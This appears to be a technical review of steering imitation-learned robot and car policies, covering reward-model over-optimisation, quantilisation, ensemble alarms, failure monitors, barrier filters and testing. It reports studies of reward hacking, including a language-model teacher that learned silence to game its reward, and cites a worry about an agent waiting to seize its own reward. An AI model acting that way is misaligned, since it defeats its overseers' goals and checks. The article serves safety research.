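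Their main theorem applies to any way of scoring a whole lifetime of behaviour and any kind of event that has not happened before. Once such an event occurs, some policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, as predicted by the same Bayesian model, while its total KL divergence from the imitator stays below a fixed limit for the rest of its lifetime. The limit depends on the lengths of the shortest programs that compute the score, recognise the event, and compute a number combining the target score with the probability of the history so far. It does not depend on how carefully the demonstrators behaved.

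The proof pairs every hypothesis with a twin that behaves identically until the event happens, then switches to the high-scoring policy. Suppose the switch adds 20 bits to the program (a real one would need far more). The twin then starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. Evidence from before the event can't lower that share, because both have made the same predictions. When the event happens, the imitator therefore assigns about a millionth of its probability to hypotheses in which the demonstrator switches. An optimiser can act as those hypotheses predict, which adds about 14 nats, once, to its KL divergence from the imitator.

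For example, the event could be the first time a car's odometer passes 100,000 kilometres. It is easy to describe, and no earlier recording shows what the demonstrator does afterwards.

More training data helps only by making the simplest unprecedented event still to come more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data. To illustrate, they compare the simplest new thing that happened to someone last month with the simplest new thing in their second month of life. Developers of self-driving cars face this problem in practice, as unprecedented road conditions keep turning up despite enormous datasets.

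### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a language model. They used reinforcement learning to train a policy built on Mixtral to write a teacher's lines in a conversation. Mixtral itself, trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines. For each student reply, the teacher received a reward from 0 to 1 based on how positive another model rated the reply. The network's design guaranteed that the teacher stayed within a set distance of Mixtral, either 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

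With a divergence limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing back, which earned 0.5 because an empty reply counts as neutral. The teacher also stopped leaving blank lines between turns, which fitted more replies into the conversation. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. Further silence added almost none, because Mixtral itself predicts that a silent conversation will stay silent. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher used nearly all of it on the same strategy and had moderate success.

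A limit of 10 nats allows behaviour that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps silent like this in even one in 22,000 training conversations. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and preferred the base model's teacher to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. When the conversation was longer but the limit stayed the same, the teacher was silent about as often as before with 10 nats and more often with 20, although the average divergence per token was lower.

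The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that an optimiser can find a simple behaviour that the imitator had not ruled out. But that behaviour, a teacher staying silent, does only mild harm. The experiment also doesn't test the claim that the highest-scoring policies tend to be simple, since silence is simple for other reasons. Cohen and colleagues discarded one of their seven training runs because the policy had not learned to earn much reward.

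### Does this apply to a four-second planner?

The theorem applies to an optimiser strong enough to find a near-perfect policy for its whole lifetime, under a KL limit that covers the same period. Cohen and colleagues are worried about an agent that waits for a suitable moment and then takes control of its own reward.

A Deep Imitative Model is very different from that. It plans four seconds of driving and its goal score covers only those four seconds, so it has no reason to wait. It also has no lifetime limit on how far it diverges from the imitation prior. It weighs the prior against the goal afresh in each plan, so its total divergence can grow without bound over a long trip. Its network is not a Bayesian imitator, so the proof doesn't apply to it. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect a route-following car to make plans that work against its owner.

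The weakness in unfamiliar scenes does carry over. A planner that searches for high-scoring paths will exploit whatever probability the network happens to assign in those scenes, and Filos and colleagues found that the score did not usefully predict crashes there. The one-time penalty may carry over as well. The network takes the car's recent positions as input, so once a goal has drawn the car into the wrong lane, staying there may look like an ordinary continuation. The network's short memory should limit this effect, which nobody seems to have measured in driving.

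A short-horizon planner has a more immediate problem, which doesn't need an unprecedented event or a clever optimiser. Its reward may be slightly wrong.

### Over-optimising a flawed reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of over-optimisation, using language models. A large reward model stood in for people's true preferences. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. As they selected harder for a small model's score, the large model's score rose at first and then fell. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

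For best-of-N, the true score followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the best number of answers is 19, for instance, the whole gain is gone by about 8,100. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from runs with up to 1,000 answers, and it then held up in a run with 60,000.

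Larger reward models and more labels gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve and used much more KL divergence for the same improvement, so a limit of 5 nats has a different effect on each method. Training directly on preference comparisons, with no separate reward model, doesn't avoid overoptimization either, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

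Ordinary noise can't explain the fall in true score. If the measured score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true score, half of any apparent gain is real on average, so choosing a higher measured score always helps on average. The true score can fall only if the errors are worse among the top-scoring answers.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) define inference-time reward hacking as the point where harder selection keeps raising the measured reward but lowers the true one. They prove that for best-of-N the average true reward can change direction at most once as $N$ grows, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

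How many proposals are too many? Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy. Without constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is

$$\frac{C}{N} + \epsilon\sqrt{N}$$

$C$ measures how rarely the base policy produces what the comparison policy would, and $\epsilon$ is the typical error of the reward model on the base policy's own answers. If $C$ is 10 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, then with ten proposals the first term is 1, because the batch may contain nothing good, and the second is 0.03. With 100 proposals, both are 0.1. With 10,000, the first is 0.001 and the second is 1, because the batch almost certainly contains an answer that the reward model badly overrates. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows with $\sqrt{N}$. In practice $\epsilon$ and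 $C$ are unknown, and the best $N$ can differ from one request to the next.

### Flawed scorers on robots

Two papers from November 2026 measured this in robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used π0.5 on 60 simulated tasks with safety rules, such as not touching a person's hand. A verifier simulated the first five steps of each proposal and scored its safety and progress. Khattar and colleagues then added one of three faults to the simulation: errors of about 10 centimetres in object positions, an arm that responded too strongly, or one that responded too weakly.

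With a perfect verifier, going from one proposal to 75 raised the share of tasks the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 49.8% and cut violations from 10.3% to 4.5%. With the faulty verifiers, selection still helped a little on average, raising safe completion to 47.0%, but violations fell only to 9.1%, so most of the safety benefit was lost.

Some tasks went much worse as the number of proposals rose. In one group of tasks near people, with an over-responsive simulated arm, going from 30 to 75 proposals cut safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. In a banana-placing task, going from 5 to 50 proposals raised violations from 40% to 80%. Khattar and colleagues picked these cases because they show the effect strongly, and each task had only ten runs per setting.

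Rejecting every proposal that the verifier flags as unsafe doesn't solve the problem. When Khattar and colleagues did this on a fixed set of saved decisions, the number of unsafe actions that passed rose from 95 with five proposals per decision to 161 with 75. A larger batch contains more actions that the verifier passes as safe and that make good progress but break a rule. Similarly, when Kwok and colleagues tested V-GPS's value function on recorded actions, its choices got worse once it had more than eight actions to choose from. The verifier they trained for RoboMonkey showed no such decline with 64.

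The planner in *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) is closer to a car's. At each step, it draws 256 noisy variations on a cloned policy's plan, each 20 steps long, scores them with a reward model, and executes the first action of their weighted average. Lowering the temperature gives the best-scoring plans more weight, so the search optimizes the score more strongly. The table shows the true return on two tasks with a simulated arm. The "synthetic" labels come from a program that ranks pairs of recordings by their true return, with some errors.

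| Planner | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no search | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Gentle search | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Hard search | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Hard search with the true reward | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |

Searching near the demonstrator improved on the demonstrator when the planner used the true reward, but did harm when it used a learned one. The reward model trained on human labels did the most harm. It agreed with 97% of held-out human judgements, yet under hard search the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. In recorded runs, the arm pulled about ten centimetres short of the handle. The cause seems to be 55 pairs whose two members the person labelling them couldn't tell apart, because a planner needs those distinctions to choose between similar plans.

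Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal the problem. One drawer model was 88% accurate on held-out pairs, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with the true returns of the planner's own proposals. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, warns that once a program optimises against a verifier, the verifier overestimates the gains and its original calibration no longer holds.

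On a window-opening task, however, search helped with every number of labels. Bakshi and Bose also tested best-of-N on noisy copies of the cloned action. When the verifier was trained on 500 comparisons, using it to choose among 16 copies was worse than taking one at random. With 2,000 comparisons, using it to choose always helped.

### When the model is too sure of itself

A Bayesian imitator spreads its probability too widely in unfamiliar situations, whereas the cloned policies that Rudner and colleagues studied have bell curves that narrow almost to a point away from the demonstrations. Training rewards a network for fitting the recorded actions tightly and never for widening its curve elsewhere, and the curve kept narrowing away from the data as training went on.

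The narrow bell curve inflates the penalty for moving away from the cloned action. Replacing the curve with a heavier-tailed distribution reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

A steered policy can stay very close to the model cloned from demonstrations and still be unsafe. If that model would drive on at full speed in an unfamiliar scene, the penalty for departing from it discourages braking.

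### Weaker steering and capped rewards

One response is to steer less, as Khattar and colleagues did by choosing a proposal at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely, instead of taking the top-scoring one. With 75 proposals and an under-responsive simulated arm, this raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. It helped about as much with an over-responsive arm but only slightly with errors in object positions, and no single setting was best for every fault.

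Khalaf and colleagues offer a way to find the right strength, but it needs some examples with true scores. In one of their tests, the reward model misjudged only the top 5% of answers. Well-tuned soft selection still earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-N with 50 or more answers to choose from.

Bakshi and Bose work out how gentle a search must be to guarantee that it does no harm. Let $\sigma$ be the spread of the scorer's errors across $N$ proposals. If a planner divides its weight equally among the best $k$, the average true gain can fall short of the apparent gain by as much as

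$$\sigma\sqrt{N/k - 1}$$

Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and $\sigma$ is 0.5. The highest-scoring of 256 plans scores about 2.8 above the average plan, but its true value could be 5.2 below the average plan's. The top 64 plans have a mean score only 1.3 above the average plan, but their mean true value is at least 0.4 above the average plan's.

To estimate $\sigma$, someone ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. With rankings based on the true return, the planner succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate tasks, but its return was only 86% to 94% of the unsteered cloned policy's. With the human-label reward model, it did not search. It also gained less than it could have on the window task, where searching harder worked better. When the person who had labelled the training data also ranked the pairs, the planner relied too heavily on the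 reward model and opened the drawer in only five of ten runs.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that weaker optimisation will generally lose too much performance to be worthwhile, because it restricts good plans as well as bad ones. The robot results suggest that this loss depends on the scorer's accuracy. Gentle search gives up much of the possible gain when the scorer is accurate, but little when it is inaccurate.

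Another safeguard is to combine the scores of several reward models and subtract a penalty where they disagree. Earlier work reviewed in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. In Bakshi and Bose's experiments with synthetic labels, an ensemble of this kind raised the return of hard search on the drawer task from 504 to 801. With human labels, search using the ensemble opened the drawer in one run of ten, presumably because models trained on the same labels make the same mistakes.

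Capping the reward limits how much a single error can matter. If every reward lies between 0 and 3 and the temperature is 1, tilting can make a plan at most about 20 times as likely. An act with a probability of 1 in 10,000 can then rise to only about 0.2%. But the cap also limits what a passenger can ask for, since a U-turn with a probability of one in a billion would still almost never happen. A cap does little for best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores. Selection exploited Khattar and colleagues' verifier even though its scores were capped.

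Huang and colleagues get a similar limit by changing how the score affects the weights. In their pessimistic method, a plan's weight rises linearly with its score instead of exponentially, and the lowest-scoring plans get no weight. Adding proposals can't push the result below a guaranteed level, but someone has to choose the slope, and the best choice depends on the reward model's unknown error.

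### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a more direct limit, called quantilisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as an error-tolerant alternative to maximising. A quantiliser ranks the base policy's actions by reward, keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction $f$ of the base policy's probability, and samples from them at random. No action becomes more than $1/f$ times as likely as it was under the base policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten one. A random pick is almost certainly fine, but a careful search using a bad criterion might find the rotten apple.

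At the junction, a quantiliser with a fraction of 5% turns right 99.8% of the time and mounts the kerb 0.2% of the time, even if the reward mistakenly ranks the kerb first. Capping the reward at 3 sets the same limit on harm but gives the passenger the turn only about 51% of the time.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out the guarantee that if the demonstrators cause an average harm of $k$ that the reward leaves out, a quantiliser causes at most $k/f$ on average. With $k = 0.01$ and $f = 0.1$, the limit is 0.1. No method that must cope with every possible hidden harm of this size has a better guarantee. But the guarantee assumes that the reward can overrate actions but not underrate them. If the reward can also underrate them without limit, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee.

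By the same analysis, planners like the Deep Imitative Model have no limit on their worst-case loss, because they pick the single path with the best sum of imitation and reward, and any single path in a continuous space has a probability of zero. A quantiliser avoids this by spreading its choice over many paths.

Carey's experiments were less encouraging than the theory. In three simulated games, quantilisers did better than agents trained to maximise a faulty reward. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the game with a hopping robot, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those, a pinball game, was the only one of the three where the guarantee applied. Carey's quantilisers were networks trained on the best recordings, so they only approximated the method in the theorem.

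Repeated decisions weaken the limit too. Suppose a crash takes three bad choices in a row, each with a probability of 1%. The base policy makes all three once in a million attempts. A quantiliser that keeps 5% at each decision can raise each probability to 20%, which makes the crash happen once in 125 attempts. Applying the 5% to whole trips would make the crash at most 20 times as likely as under the base policy, but a car can't sample complete trips before it knows what other drivers will do.

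*Embedded Agency* also asks where a trusted distribution would come from. Caps and quantilisers multiply the model's probabilities, so they protect people only if the model already gives harmful acts a low probability.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues try to repair the model with a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every hypothesis about the demonstrator that is still reasonably plausible, and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose two hypotheses remain about what a driver does in sudden fog. One gives braking 60% and pulling over 40%, and the other gives them 30% and 70%. The imitator brakes with probability 30%, pulls over with probability 40%, and asks a demonstrator for help the remaining 30% of the time.

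If the true demonstrator is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. A KL limit relative to this imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit relative to the demonstrator. No policy within the limit can do something the demonstrator would never do.

Somebody has to answer when the policy asks for help, and while a robot arm can wait for an answer, a car in fog often can't. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the probability of asking goes to zero, in the sense that the sum of its cubes over all time is finite. That still allows many requests. If the probability fell as one over the square root of the number of steps, it would be 1% at step 10,000, after about 200 requests.

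There is also no practical way to build the imitator yet, so nobody has tested it. Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble of models might be a step towards one. They are reluctant to recommend an ensemble where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility.

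## Limits, alarms and tests for a steered policy

Nobody can yet build the pessimistic imitator, but several ordinary networks trained on the same recordings can serve part of its purpose. Their predictions tend to be similar where recordings are plentiful, but nothing in training makes them similar where there are none. When the predictions differ, it can therefore be a sign that a scene is unfamiliar.

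### An alarm from disagreement

Filos and colleagues built this idea into the Deep Imitative Model and called the result robust imitative planning. They train several copies of the network, each from a different random start and on a different random resample of the recordings. Each copy $k$ gives a plan its own imitation prior $q_k$. The alarm is the variance of the log scores:

$$u(\text{plan}) = \mathrm{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(\text{plan}\mid\text{scene})\big]$$

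The planner also uses the copies to choose a plan. The cautious version maximises the worst score that any copy gives, plus the usual goal term:

$$\min_k \log q_k(\text{plan}\mid\text{scene}) + \log p(\text{goal}\mid\text{plan})$$

A milder version replaces the minimum with the average. Suppose a car that has never seen a roundabout considers three plans that serve the goal equally well:

| Plan | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Worst | Average | Variance |
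|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the island | −1 | −30 | −28 | −30 | −19.7 | 175 |
| Round it the wrong way | −25 | −2 | −27 | −27 | −18.0 | 129 |
| Round it the right way | −8 | −9 | −7 | −9 | −8.0 | 0.7 |

A planner that relied on network 1 would drive over the island, and one that relied on network 2 would go round the wrong way. The correct plan ranks first whether plans are compared by their worst score or their average. The goal can still change this choice. If it adds 25 points to the plan that crosses the island, that plan's worst score rises to −5, and the car crosses the island.

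The alarm uses the variance of the networks' scores for the chosen plan, so it does not sound here. It sounds only when the scores for the best available plan differ widely. Switching positions from metres to centimetres changes a raw log density but not the variance, because the switch shifts every network's score equally. But the variance misses plans that all the networks score low, since three scores of −40 have a variance of zero. The alarm therefore needs a minimum score as well.

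Filos and colleagues tested the planners on CARNOVEL, a set of CARLA driving tasks with features that the training town lacked. A trip counted as a success only if the car arrived without an infraction.

| Planner | Odd-angled turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-driven network | 66% | 60% | 20% | 5% |
| Deep Imitative Model | 74% | 70% | 20% | 47% |
| Ensemble, best score | 69% | 75% | 6% | 51% |
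| Ensemble, average score | 84% | 98% | 38% | 65% |
| Ensemble, worst score | 87% | 88% | 42% | 63% |

The "best score" planner rates each plan by the highest score any network gives it. It did no better overall than a single network, so the gain from using several networks depends on how the planner combines their scores. Even the cautious planners failed on more than half of the roundabout trips. On odd-angled turns, averaging raised the success rate but also led to 7.9 infractions per kilometre, against 5.6 for the single network, though both figures are very uncertain.

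To test the alarm, Filos and colleagues collected, for each method, 50 scenes that ended in a crash and checked the warning signal four seconds beforehand. The ensemble's variance was a useful warning, unlike the single network's score. They show this in a plot but give no overall accuracy figure, so it is hard to know how often the alarm would interrupt an ordinary trip.

Their adaptive version, AdaRIP, asks an expert to take over when the variance passes a threshold, then updates the networks using the expert's actions. Since this changes the weights, AdaRIP is a form of retraining. Engineers choose an acceptable rate of missed warnings and set the threshold to match it on separate validation data. On the hardest CARNOVEL tasks, success rose as the expert's demonstrations accumulated. The expert was CARLA's autopilot, which is always ready to take over, unlike a passenger who isn't watching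 the road. Filos and colleagues also warn that the updates need many demonstrations and can make the networks forget earlier skills.

### Steering back towards the demonstrations

An alarm can also switch on a correction. Sun and Song (2025), in *Latent Policy Barrier*, use the policy's own vision network to turn each demonstration image into a list of numbers. At deployment, they do the same with the current image, giving $z$, and measure its squared distance from the nearest demonstration:

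$$\delta(z) = \lVert z - z_{\text{nearest}}\rVert^2$$

When $\delta$ is below a threshold, the policy acts alone. Above it, a second network predicts where each proposed action sequence would lead, and guidance pushes the sequence towards outcomes with a smaller $\delta$. This happens only in the last few noise-removal steps, because predictions from very noisy actions are unreliable. The second network learns from the demonstrations and from runs by half-trained versions of the policy. These runs are useful because they go wrong in many ways, and they need no labels.

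With a fifth of the usual demonstrations, the correction raised success on a simulated two-armed task from 68% to 85%, and on hanging up a tool from 27% to 39%. Retraining the policy on its own successful runs reached 79% and 29%. On a real robot that fits a belt around two pulleys, success rose from 55% to 75%, with 40 runs for each method. The benefit shrank as the number of demonstrations grew. The method also needs the original demonstrations and a new prediction network for each task. Sun and Song say it corrects only small, short-term deviations.

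This correction can work against a user who asks for something that no demonstrator did, because the distance rises and the correction pulls the robot back. Raising the threshold gives the user more freedom but delays the correction when the robot drifts by accident. *ReGuide* (2026) limits guidance to situations where the policy has drifted but can still recover.

### Alarms for policies with several behaviours

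Detecting failures by unfamiliarity alone causes false alarms, because a policy may still work well with a new tablecloth. Variance among the policy's proposed actions is also misleading. If half the proposals turn left at a junction and half turn right, the variance is large even if the policy can make either turn reliably.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore require two signals before raising an alarm. One is a series of unfamiliar observations. To measure unfamiliarity, they train a network on successful runs to copy the outputs of a fixed random network. It copies them badly when observations are unlike those it was trained on. The other is high entropy, meaning the proposed actions are scattered instead of gathered around a few clear choices. In five simulated and real environments, this method predicted failures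 earlier and more accurately than the alternatives they tried.

Requiring both signals reduces false alarms but can miss unfamiliar situations. The cloned policies that Rudner and colleagues studied grew more certain in such situations, so their actions would have low entropy and the alarm would not go off.

*ActProbe* (2026) uses only the size of each action sequence and its consistency with the previous one. It needs no access to the policy's internals, so it suits a policy running on someone else's server. However, a user who changes the goal halfway through a task will also make consecutive sequences inconsistent, which could trigger a false alarm. Anyone using such an alarm on a steered policy should test how it responds to goal changes.

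Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, designed a monitor specifically for steering by choice. It works as follows:

1. The policy proposes ten action sequences, and a learned world model predicts the result of each.
2. A vision-language model describes the results in words, such as "the robot puts the cup in the left bin".
3. A second vision-language model assigns a probability to each description that matches the request, and to the option "none of the above".
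4. The monitor keeps every option whose probability passes a threshold.
5. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the user a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct its movement.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses labelled examples to limit how often the correct answer falls outside the kept set. The monitor gives each calibration task an error score based on the lowest probability the model assigned to a correct option. With 80 calibration tasks and an allowed error of 15%, it sets the threshold at the 69th smallest score. The kept set then includes all the correct options at least 85% of the time. This guarantee assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks and that the descriptions match what the actions would do.

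In the cup task, people had to intervene for 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 16% when disagreement between several policies triggered the alarm. In the block-insertion task, the figures were 5% and 26%. Disagreement about exact movements often doesn't matter, since there are many good ways to pick up a cup. Yuan and colleagues recalibrate the monitor after adding learned corrections to the policy. A large change in steering strength also warrants recalibration, because it changes which actions the monitor receives.

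A failure monitor can also score a policy's proposed actions. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) used one to choose among the actions proposed by the policy π0, which raised success on one benchmark from 83.4% to 87.4%. But like any scorer, a monitor becomes less reliable when a program optimises against it, so the system needs a different monitor to check the chosen actions.

### Limits that a reward can't outweigh

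An alarm can detect trouble but not prevent it. For prevention, engineers usually start by adding a soft penalty to the goal score. Suppose a delivery robot loses 100 points for hitting a kerb it can't climb and 5 points for each metre of lawn it crosses. It avoids the kerb if the other route crosses 10 metres of lawn, but drives at the kerb if the other route crosses 30 metres. A large enough gain in the rest of the score will outweigh any penalty with a fixed weight. INSPO also uses penalties for its constraints, but it then favours candidates whose next few actions break no rule.

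The alternatives give stronger guarantees under particular assumptions:

| Limit | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Soft cost | Nothing, since a larger reward can outweigh it | The weight suits every situation |
| Projection | The corrected plan obeys the constraint | The machine can follow the corrected plan |
| Barrier function | A machine that starts in the safe region stays there | The motion model and positions are accurate, and a safe control is always available |
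| Braking along the path | The robot can always stop before a harmful contact | Known limits on sensor error, on other objects' motion and on the robot's tracking error |
| Priority order | A small step for a lower priority does not raise a higher-priority cost | Small steps and accurate costs with usable gradients |

Projection replaces a forbidden plan with the nearest permitted one. If a planned position lies half a metre inside an obstacle, the program moves it to the obstacle's edge. Moving a single position can put a corner in the path that no car could drive, so the car might still hit the obstacle even though the planned path is guaranteed to avoid it.

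A barrier function controls how fast a machine may approach danger. Let $h$ be the distance to the car in front minus a safety margin. The controller must satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.5 per second, the car may close the gap at up to 5 metres per second when it has 10 metres to spare, 1 metre per second when it has 2, and not at all when it reaches the margin.

This works only if the barrier applies to the motion the car will carry out. Some methods for diffusion policies instead apply it from one noise-removal step to the next, but those steps are stages in computing the plan and don't correspond to moments in the drive. In *PC-Diffuser*, Ku and Lyu (2026) argue that the guarantee should cover the car's actual motion. At each noise-removal step, their method simulates how a car would follow the current estimate of the finished plan. It then keeps the steering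 and reduces the speed wherever the barrier requires it.

PC-Diffuser was tested on 68 scenarios built from real traffic recordings. Diffusion Planner had crashed in all of them. It still crashed in 74% when guided away from other vehicles, and in 79% to 89% with barriers applied across the noise-removal steps. With PC-Diffuser, the crash rate was 10%. Correcting only the finished plan gave a crash rate of 17%, so letting the network adapt to each correction helps. PC-Diffuser took five times as long as the original planner and produced two plans per second.

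The remaining crashes are consistent with the theorem because the simulation does not meet all of the theorem's assumptions. Ku and Lyu attribute the crashes to simulated drivers who sometimes close in on the car from all sides. Their proof that a safe speed always exists assumes the car can choose a speed of zero, and it considers only the car's own motion. A real car needs time to stop, and another driver may hit it after it has stopped.

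Barriers can also push a policy into unfamiliar situations. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) tested a robot arm that sorted blocks while a person reached into the same space. A barrier function moved the arm aside, often to positions missing from the demonstrations, and the robot completed 43% of runs. The paper's filter instead keeps the arm on its planned path and changes only its speed. Before each short movement, the filter calculates everywhere the person and the arm could be and checks that the arm could still stop in time. If the check fails, the arm follows the last stopping motion that passed. The robot completed 80% of runs with this filter.

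Braking works well here because the policy receives no speed information, so slowing the arm doesn't give it inputs unlike those in its training data. But braking can't get the arm around an obstacle that never moves. For a car, an emergency stop in dense traffic can itself be dangerous.

### Putting the limits in order

A strict priority order says that no gain on a lower priority can justify a loss on a higher one. In *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, Jia and How use such an order to keep a delivery robot off kerbs first and lawns second. Let $g$ be the kerb cost and $f$ the lawn cost. Ordinary guidance would change the plan in the direction $-\nabla f$. Their method uses $-d$ instead, where

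$$d = \nabla f + \lambda\nabla g, \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left(\frac{\phi - \nabla f\cdot\nabla g}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2},\,0\right)$$

and $\phi$ is the rate at which the kerb cost must fall. It is large when the current kerb cost is large, unless the gradient is too small to support a fast decrease.

For example, suppose $\nabla f = (-2, 1)$, $\nabla g = (1, 0)$ and $\phi = 0.5$. Following the lawn preference alone would raise the kerb cost at a rate of 2. The formula gives $\lambda = 2.5$ and $d = (0.5, 1)$, so the kerb cost falls at a rate of 0.5 while the plan keeps all its progress in the second direction. If the lawn preference already lowers the kerb cost fast enough, $\lambda$ is zero and the plan follows the lawn preference alone.

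The program then applies the same order to 16 finished plans. It keeps those with nearly the lowest kerb cost, and among them those with nearly the lowest lawn cost. It considers progress towards the goal only among the plans that remain, so a plan that fails on kerbs can't make up for it by arriving sooner.

Averaged over three repeats of 60 simulated deliveries:

| Method | Deliveries completed | Lawn crossed per delivery | Failures at a kerb or step |
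|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 44.3 | 9.24 m | 12.0 |
| Choosing in priority order, no guidance | 48.0 | 7.01 m | 9.0 |
| Best three fixed weightings | 49.7–51.0 | 6.34–6.84 m | 5.7–8.3 |
| Guidance and choice in priority order | 56.0 | 2.60 m | 2.0 |

The robot drove about nine metres further per delivery to achieve this. In three of the 180 runs, it followed low-cost ground into a dead end that it could leave only by climbing a kerb. Each step followed the priorities, but the costs did not account for whether the robot could still reach its goal afterwards.

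A fixed weight can work as well as the priority method when the costs have a similar size in every task. On a set of object-moving tasks, the two methods were indistinguishable. When a robot had to steer a rod between obstacles, both could reach 100% success, but the fixed weight did so at only one of the eight values tested, while the priority method did so across settings from 0.1 to 1,000. However, the priority method's guarantee holds only for small steps, and its success fell to 75% with a step size four times larger.

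### How to test the combination

A test programme has to cover the settings that users will be able to choose. A workable procedure is:

1. List the permitted goals and the situations in which users may request them. Include some goals that the system should refuse.
2. Choose several steering strengths, from zero to the highest that anyone can set.
3. Run every goal at every strength from the same set of starting situations, with all alarms and filters switched on.
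4. Report separately how often the policy pursued the requested goal, how often it completed a task properly, and how often it broke a safety rule. Also report how often a run passed on all three.
5. Repeat some runs with faults, such as a misplaced waypoint, a delayed sensor or an object in the wrong position.
6. Fix the permitted range of strengths, then confirm it in situations that nobody used to choose it.

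The separate measures matter because steering often improves one at the expense of another. For example, pushing a robot's arm made it attempt the right task and then fail. In the rod experiment, success recovered at very large weights on obstacle avoidance, but only because the robot had stopped following the requested route. Task success can also hide unsafe behavior. In Römer and colleagues' tests of their braking filter, the robot completed 79% of real tasks without the filter and 80% with it, but without the filter it broke a safety limit in every run.

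The numbers of runs grow quickly. Ten goals, five strengths and 50 runs of each combination make 2,500 runs. If a combination has no failures in $n$ independent runs, the highest failure rate still consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 50 runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 5.8%, and a single failure raises it to 9.1%. Showing at the same confidence level that the rate is below 1% takes 299 runs without a failure, and below 0.1% takes almost 3,000. The braking filter had no violations in 30 runs per task, which is compatible with violations in up to 9.5% of runs, so confidence in it has to come mainly from the proof and its assumptions.

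If all 2,500 runs are clean, a reported failure rate below 0.12% applies only to the average over the tested mixture. Only 50 of those runs are relevant to a user who always chooses the same goal at the highest strength. Testing many combinations also produces some clean results by luck. If all 50 combinations failed 5.8% of the time, a tester should still expect two or three to show no failures. Even if every run is clean, a tester who wants 95% confidence about all 50 combinations at once can claim only that each fails less than about 13% of the time.

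Testers can do more runs in simulation than on the real system, but the simulator's errors can affect every run in the same way. Testers should use real runs to check the combinations that came closest to failure in simulation.

### Why a safe base policy isn't enough

A certificate for the base policy covers the plans that policy tends to choose, but steering changes how often it chooses them. At the earlier junction, the base policy mounts the kerb once in 10,000 attempts, so there is a 78% chance that this never happens in 2,500 test runs. With the mistaken kerb reward, the steered policy mounts the kerb 53% of the time, even though its weights are identical.

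Tests of the base policy still apply to the steered policy if there is a known limit on how much steering can raise an action's probability. For example, if tests show that the base policy causes harm in less than 0.1% of single decisions, choosing the best of 32 of its proposals causes harm in less than 3.2%. As with quantilisers, this bound on harm weakens quickly when the harm takes several decisions to cause.

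A filter that checks every final plan is easier to certify separately from the policy. The braking filter's proof does not depend on how the policy produced the plan, so it still holds when someone changes the goal or the reward. The proof's assumptions need rechecking if the robot moves to a place with faster objects or worse sensors. Task success needs new tests even when the proof holds, because a strange request may make the filter stop the robot constantly.

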